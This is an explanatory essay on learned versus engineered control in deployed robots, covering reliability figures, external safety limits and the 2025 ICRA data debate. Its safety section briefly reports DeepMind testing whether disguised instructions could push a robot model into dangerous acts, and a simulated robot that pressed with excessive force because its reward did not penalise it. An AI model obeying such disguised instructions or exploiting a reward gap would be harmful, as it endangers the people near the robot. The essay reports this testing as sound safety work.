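Waymo is Goldberg's other example. He writes that he has "been told" its success comes from combining learned and engineered parts. When a taxi meets unfamiliar circumstances, a person logs in remotely to guide it. Goldberg gives no figures for how often this happens.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its vision-language-action models at customers' sites. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. In a trial it announced in November 2026, Google DeepMind put its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models in Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. The robots' job was to take loose metal brackets out of bins and lay them on trays in the order each car needs (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba*, 2026).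 They worked on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

| Robot and job | Learned | Engineered | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambi, sorting parcels | Distance estimates, choice of grasp | Methods such as inverse kinematics and motion planning | A person helps |
| Waymo, driving taxis | Part of the driving software | Part of the driving software | A person guides the car remotely |
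| Weave, folding laundry | Folding movements | Not described | Remote specialists step in |
| Ultra, packing orders | Packing movements | Division of the job into subtasks | Remote staff step in |
| Apollo 2, sorting car parts | Choice of next step, movements of arms and hands | Required order of parts | The robot corrects itself; no human role reported |

Ultra's robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If this is a share of time, as in Weave's figures, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In theory, one person could then look after 28 robots, but the number would be lower in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at once. Ultra's graph of packing speed covers a range of 125 to 175 items an hour, without exact values.

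Ultra's account also directly challenges Goldberg's argument. Conventional automation had failed at order packing because the packaging is soft and the items vary so widely, and Ultra considers traditional methods too rigid for the job. The company prefers a method that improves with more data instead of more hours of engineering. Recordings from working robots improved the learned models here too. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to pretraining, runs of missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Adding Ultra's recordings raised packing speed. So the flywheel can work without a conventional planner choosing the movements, provided that people are on call.

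The Mercedes-Benz trial had a success rate of 96%. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* both say that one model reasons about the workflow while another moves the arms and hands. DeepMind trained the system on real demonstrations and on thousands of simulations built from camera recordings of real scenes. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly in a few weeks of further training and lost very little performance in the factory.

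This is evidence that learned models can choose both the steps and the movements of a real factory job. Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026) calls the trial an experimental project for now. Neither newspaper gives the number of attempts, the robot's speed or the definition of a success. The definition matters because if each bracket has a 96% chance of landing in the right place, a tray of ten is fully correct only 66% of the time. If 96% is instead the rate for whole trays, the rate per bracket is about 99.6%.

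None of these deployments is a controlled comparison. The robots do different jobs and the companies define success differently, so we cannot use the figures to rank the methods. Ultra and Weave did compare versions of a model on the same job, but nobody ran the same robot with and without an engineered planner. The companies also choose what to publish, and a supplier would probably not announce that a warehouse had returned its robots after a month.

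### A thousand operations a day

At 1,000 operations a day, a robot with a 96% success rate fails 40 times and one with a 99% success rate fails 10 times. Failing only once a day requires a 99.9% success rate.

Whether 40 failures in 1,000 are acceptable depends on how much work it takes to correct each one. Suppose a person can place a bracket in 5 seconds, and correcting a robot's mistake takes 2 minutes. Placing all 1,000 by hand would take 83 minutes. At a 96% success rate, a person would spend 80 minutes on corrections, so the robot would save only 3 minutes of labour and would be unlikely to pay for itself. At 99%, corrections would take 20 minutes, and saving about an hour of labour could be enough to cover the robot's price. At 99.9%, corrections would take 2 minutes.

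One retry would raise a 96% success rate to 99.84% if the robot noticed every failure and the second try succeeded as often as the first. But real failures tend to repeat, because a bracket wedged in the corner of a bin is still wedged on the second try. The robots in the Mercedes-Benz trial corrected some of their own mistakes, so the 96% may already include retries.

In Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), Generalist describes its model as reaching "production-level success rates". Whether a success rate is high enough for production depends on the job. Ambi's machines are commercially useful at roughly 99.4% because dropping a parcel usually does little harm, but a missing bracket could hold up a production line, and a broken glass in a kitchen could injure someone.

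UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task. A narrow engineered machine like Ambi's is an example of the first option.

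### Why safety limits sit outside the policy

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when the failure is a dropped parcel, but not when it is a blow to someone's head. Engineers therefore put the most important safety limits in separate hardware and simple software that can override the policy. An emergency stop cuts power to the motors, immediately or after braking, regardless of the policy's commands.

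The main reason for this separation is that nobody can test a large network long enough to show that it is safe. Safety engineers rate a protective circuit by its chance of a dangerous failure per hour. A level that robot makers commonly use from ISO 13849, an international standard for machine control systems, requires that chance to be below one in a million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Ambi's 200,000 hours are about 7% of that. Engineers can instead show by calculation that a simple circuit meets the level, because its parts have known failure rates and a second channel can take over if one fails.

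The limits come from ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added the rules for robots that work near people, which had been in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, since 2016. One approach is to limit how hard the robot can press. The 2016 document allows about 150 newtons of steady force on a worker's upper arm. In the BIRD experiments, the simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch pressed with over 3,000 newtons, about 20 times as much. A force limit outside the policy would have stopped the robot even though its reward function did not penalise pressing that hard.

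Another approach is to slow or stop the robot before anyone can reach it. Leaving out the safety margins, the distance it has to keep is

$$d = v_p\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b$$

where $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, and $b$ is how far it moves while braking. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second, a stopping time of 0.2 seconds and a braking distance of 10 centimetres. A sensor circuit that reacts in 0.02 seconds needs 47 centimetres. A large model that takes 0.3 seconds needs 1.2 metres. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, which adds further delay.

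Limits imposed during training, like those that kept simulated humanoids from shaking, do not replace these protections. They make a policy less likely to break a limit, but cannot guarantee that it will stay within the limit in situations it was not trained on.

Learned models still have a part in safety, because a force limit cannot recognise every danger, such as a robot gently handing a child a knife. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes combining traditional physical safety measures with safety training for the models. The reasoning model of that earlier version can detect people nearby and call a function that brings the robot to a safe stop, which Parada calls a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. For version 2.5, DeepMind tested whether disguised instructions could get the robot to do something dangerous.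 News reports put the share it resisted at 98.8% or 99.5%, and even the higher figure means that one attempt in 200 would succeed.

Cutting the power is the standard remedy when a robot becomes unsafe. A wheeled robot then stays where it is, but a two-legged humanoid may fall on somebody. Verdict's *Apptronik opens robot training hub in Austin, Texas and debuts Apollo 2* quotes Apptronik's chief commercial officer, Barry Phillips, as saying that the company's wheeled robots align with current industrial safety standards, but he claimed only "maximum adaptability" for the two-legged version.

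### The 2025 debate in Atlanta

In May 2025, the robotics conference ICRA ended with a public debate, moderated by Goldberg, on whether data will solve robotics and automation. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) is a version of that debate published in *Science Robotics*. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech spoke for data. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss institute EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke for models, meaning explicit descriptions of how the world works, such as equations of motion.

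The debate's organisers assigned the sides. Grassmann (2025) explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that each of the six speakers gave a three-minute pitch for an extreme position and then moved towards their own opinion, and that all six favoured some mixture of the positions. The debate is therefore more useful for learning the arguments than for judging how opinion is divided among roboticists.

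Rus argued that equations work in controlled settings but fail outside them. No one can write out the physics of folding laundry in a form that a robot could use. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how her group uses sensors to record volunteers' movements, gaze and fingertip pressure while they cook. The most concrete evidence came from Tedrake, whose group's two-armed robot learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the demonstrations grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand. That would answer one of the main objections to copying, that small errors build up. But the account gives no success rates, and Allshire and colleagues' box-folding policy, also pretrained on thousands of hours of data, could not recover until people recorded corrections for it.

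Garg argued for data because robotics is split into communities with separate methods, and large datasets give them a common base for the first time in years. He expects a long period of trial and measurement before anyone can work out good theories. Rus and Tedrake argued that robotics is following the same path as sailing ships, internal combustion engines and early computers, which engineers developed by observation long before they fully understood the science.

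Kaelbling worried about relying on machines that nobody fully understands. Without models, she said, we risk "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Park added that a system that handles more than 99 percent of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest, as a self-driving car might. He also objected to the electricity, water and tedious data collection that foundation models require, and argued that using known principles of motion and force would reduce how much a robot has to learn.

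Billard accepted that data comes first but said "it is insufficient on its own". In her view a robot, like a student, needs good examples more than many examples, and only data that contains something new is worth adding. The scaling experiment with the computer mouse supports this, since extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. It does not support the further claim that someone has to turn the examples into an explicit model, because the policies improved with variety alone.

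Garg favored a hybrid approach, according to MIT CSAIL. In his examples, robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could have anticipated. Goldberg recalled a demonstration in which a robot that used no learning shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a razor, and he jokingly suggested that the data side try it the following year.

### Whether learning will replace the engineered parts

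Supporters of the data-driven approach can accept everything Goldberg says about Ambi and still regard the engineered modules as temporary, useful until the learned part can work without them. Goldberg agrees that this is true in the long run. He cites Rich Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that general methods that learn from data have overtaken carefully designed ones throughout AI. But he doubts that investors and the public will wait for the same to happen in robotics.

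*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on the blog It Can Think by a former supporter of planners and modules, predicts that robots will still have modules, but that training will shape them together and the data available for each part will determine the boundaries between them. Although the post defends relying on data, it expects human demonstrations to reach a limit, after which robots will improve through their own practice.

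In Google's robots, a learned model took over some of the work that engineered parts had done. Around 2021, Google's SayCan system used a language model to choose among a robot's skills, while a conventional planner drove the robot to locations that engineers had entered by hand. The skills worked only in certain settings and did not combine well. RT-2, a later vision-language-action model from Google, could handle much of the same complexity, though its movements were still clumsy.

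Learned control also now covers more of the robot's body. Earlier Gemini Robotics models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for tasks at a table, but the July 2026 version controls the whole body, from feet to fingertips. Nearly every humanoid company had already switched to learned control for walking.

Ambi uses one learned network, PRIME-1, for several jobs that engineers can still test separately. In February 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company was offering four skills that use PRIME-1 for other makers' warehouse robots: identifying, inspecting, picking and placing items.

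Some engineering has moved from the robot into its training, so counting the modules on a finished robot underestimates how much engineering went into it. The Allen Institute's policy for picking up household objects runs without a motion planner, but a planner generated all the demonstrations it was trained on. FetchMan's humanoid likewise learned from a scripted controller. An audience member in Atlanta made a similar point by asking about synthetic data, which comes from a simulator and therefore from a model that people wrote.

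Motor controllers and safety circuits seem likely to remain engineered the longest. Fast controllers cost little, and the theory of chunked movements relies on them to reduce errors between the policy's observations. A safety circuit is useful because it does not depend on what the robot has learned. A better policy would trigger it less often, but the circuit would still have to work when the policy failed.
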